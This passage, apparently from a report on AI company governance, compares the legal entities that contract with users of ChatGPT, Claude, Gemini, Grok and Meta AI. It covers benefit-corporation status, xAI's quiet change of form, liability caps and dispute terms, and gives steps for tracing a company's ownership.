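| Grok | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada LLC | The same Nevada LLC | SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of the votes |
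| Meta AI | Meta Platforms, Inc., a Delaware corporation | Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, an Irish company | Mark Zuckerberg, through his supervoting shares |

Meta's entries come from its general and supplemental terms. The US version of the supplemental terms names the American parent (Meta, 2025), and the Irish version names the subsidiary (Meta, 2025). The disclosure for the Meta AI app refers to the same supplemental terms.

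Of these users, only Claude's American customers have a contract with a public benefit corporation. A Claude user in Denmark contracts with an Irish subsidiary, and the European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) states that Anthropic's affiliates are not parties to the contract.

AI companies do not always treat British users like other European users. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give them a contract with the Delaware LLC, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) assigns them to Google LLC, but Anthropic uses its Irish company for them.

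Which company a user has a contract with can also depend on how they use the product. People who use Grok inside the social network X agree to X's terms instead. Developers who build apps for ChatGPT have a contract with another company, OpenAI, LLC, according to OpenAI's terms for them.

### Why the form is hard to see

Users cannot tell from a mission statement in a product's terms whether the company's directors must follow it. OpenAI's terms include its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which govern Grok, describe a mission "to advance our collective understanding of the universe". OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to follow the mission on safety and security, whereas SpaceX is an ordinary corporation. The letters "PBC" in Anthropic's name are a better clue, but only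 for users who already know what they stand for.

Looking up the company may not help either. Three of the five American entities in the table are LLCs, whose operating agreements are private. A Delaware PBC must send its stockholders a report on its public benefit but doesn't have to publish it.

The structure can also change without notice to users. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that seriously harm users, but this does not cover a new owner or a new board several levels above OpenAI OpCo, because neither changes the terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect in October 2025 and were still in force the following July, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board in the meantime.

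Companies can transfer a user's contract to someone else. OpenAI may transfer it to any affiliate, subsidiary or successor, and SpaceXSI may transfer it to anyone. Users may not transfer it under either company's terms. OpenAI's European terms add that a transfer will not affect consumers' rights and that users who dislike it can leave.

It is hard to estimate how many people know what kind of company makes the AI they use. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), who studied the terms of generative AI services, note that people often do not understand terms of use well, even though the terms are legally binding. This finding is about contracts in general and does not measure awareness of nonprofits or PBCs. But people who have not taken in the terms are unlikely to have noticed the company's name in them, and even less likely to have looked up its parent.

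### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Musk's xAI, which launched Grok, became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. It had dropped that status by May 2024, but the change went largely unnoticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025. In May 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its commitment to remain a nonprofit, even a lawyer for Musk still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing.

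xAI's users had little chance of noticing. A company that gives up benefit status has to file the change with the state, but it does not have to tell its customers. The contract would not have helped, because xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) from that January named xAI, L.L.C. as the other party. Nevada's benefit status is for corporations, so it must have belonged to another company in the group. Someone who looked up the LLC would have found no sign of the status even while xAI still had it.

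Nevada requires benefit corporations to produce an annual report, but most benefit corporations in the studies described earlier published none, so a missing report would have been poor evidence that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation.

When the status ended, users lost no right they could have enforced. The only change was that the directors now had the same duty as an ordinary corporation's board.

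It is still hard to tell which company is behind Grok. By February 2025, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) named X.AI LLC instead of xAI, L.L.C. SpaceX bought xAI a year later, but xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) still named X.AI LLC in April. The October 2026 version names SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and does not explain whether this is X.AI LLC renamed or a different company.

If SpaceX set up a new LLC, someone harmed by Grok in 2025 might have to sue a different entity from the one named in the current terms. Either way, Grok's users have no contract with SpaceX itself.

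### What a stock-market listing makes public

A company that lists its shares in the US must disclose far more. Before selling them, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. The statement describes its share classes, largest holders, directors and main risks, and the company must attach its certificate of incorporation. Anyone could read in Anthropic's October 2026 filing how a single share would carry 50.1% of the general vote.

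After the listing, the company continues to disclose information through annual and quarterly reports, and a proxy statement before each annual meeting. It generally has four business days to report certain events, including a change of control, the departure of a director and many changes to its certificate. If Anthropic wanted to give up its PBC status, it would have to explain the proposal to stockholders in a public filing, so it could hardly keep the change quiet for 15 months, as xAI did while it was private.

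Listing also makes a PBC's benefit report much easier to obtain. Stockholders are entitled to the report, and a user can become one by buying a single Anthropic share. A report sent to thousands of stockholders is unlikely to stay private for long anyway.

Securities law is designed for investors, however, so it leaves out a lot that users might want to know. A listed lab does not normally have to publish its safety committee's minutes or the warnings its staff give to managers. It would probably have to disclose a six-month delay that seriously affected its revenue, but not necessarily the behaviour in testing that led to the delay.

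OpenAI is not publicly traded, so outsiders rely on what it chooses to publish, the commitments the attorneys general made it accept, and what comes out in court. Some of the most useful evidence has appeared almost by accident, such as the campaign-finance filing that names the owner of OpenAI OpCo.

### What the form changes for a user

Contract, privacy, consumer and injury law apply to an AI company whatever its form. An ordinary corporation owes its users no less care than a PBC does, and a PBC that leaks its customers' data cannot cite its public benefit as a defense.

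The contracts themselves show no sign that companies with a mission treat users more generously. Four of the developers limit how much they will pay a user in the US, to a fixed sum or to what the user has paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI counts the payments of the past 12 months and Anthropic those of the past six. Google (2026) also uses 12 months but has a higher fixed sum, and SpaceXSI sets no period. For a free user, and for someone who has paid $20 a month for two years (an illustrative price), the limits are:

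| Company | Free user | Subscriber after two years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | $100 | $120 |
| Google | $200 | $240 |
| SpaceXSI | $100 | $480 |

The only PBC among the contracting companies has the lowest limit for this subscriber. Google and SpaceXSI also make exceptions for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and they should not bind an injured bystander who never accepted the terms.

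The rules on disputes vary just as much. OpenAI sends most claims to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Google's users can go to court in Santa Clara County, California. SpaceXSI requires most disputes to go to courts in two Texas counties and gives users one year to bring a federal claim. It also asks users to give up class actions, in which many people sue together, against both the company and its affiliates. A user who accepts Grok's terms may therefore be giving up a way to sue SpaceX, even though the contract is not with SpaceX.

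Users' written legal protection depends more on where they live than on the company's form. OpenAI's European terms let consumers use their local courts and recognise statutory rights that no contract can remove. Anthropic's Irish company does not limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Google (2026) gives consumers in the EEA a legal guarantee covering its services for as long as it supplies them. A Danish consumer has clearer written protection from an ordinary Irish subsidiary than an American has from Anthropic, PBC. SpaceXSI names no separate European company in its terms, but it applies Irish law to European users and accepts that they keep their home country's mandatory protections.

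A company's legal form can affect users indirectly. A PBC's board can turn down the highest bidder in favour of one that promises to protect users' data, and any user can complain to the attorney general about a nonprofit parent's conduct. Users have no right to make the directors act in either case. For most people choosing a chatbot, the privacy settings and terms will matter more from day to day, and the corporate structure matters mainly for deciding how far to trust the company's promises about the future.

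### How to check a company

Anyone can carry out most of these checks online, although some documents cost money:

1. **Find the exact legal name in the terms.** Choose the version for the right country and product, and note the ending, such as "Inc.", "LLC" or "PBC". A small difference in the name can mean a different company.
2. **Search the register of the state where the company was formed.** Delaware's free search shows the type of entity, its date of formation and its registered agent. It does not show the owners.
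3. **Order the certificate of incorporation and every amendment.** For a corporation, these documents show the share classes and any public benefit. The original certificate alone is not enough, because a company may since have changed its form, as xAI did. For an LLC, the equivalent document reveals very little, so the next step is to find its parent.
4. **Trace the parent.** A listed company's annual report normally includes a list of its significant subsidiaries. In federal lawsuits, corporations also have to disclose any parent corporation.
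5. **Search the SEC's database, EDGAR.** For a listed company, the proxy statement is usually the quickest guide to who has the votes. A private company may have filed a short notice of a share sale, called Form D, which names its directors and executives but not the terms of its stock.
6. **Read the tax return of any nonprofit in the group.** Charities file Form 990, which lists directors, pay and related organisations. It can appear many months after the end of the year it covers.
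7. **Look at the attorney general's website.** California publishes charity filings and its 2025 memorandum with OpenAI. Delaware has published an account of its own review.

A ChatGPT user can first identify OpenAI OpCo, LLC, whose company number, 7063675, appears in the European terms. The user can then confirm in Delaware's register that the company exists. The campaign-finance filing lists OpenAI Global, LLC as OpCo's member, and OpenAI's own description of its structure covers the PBC and the Foundation at the top. The PBC's certificate shows the Foundation's special shares and the rule that puts the mission first on safety. Users can find little more than this, because the current LLC agreements and the safety committee's contract remain private.
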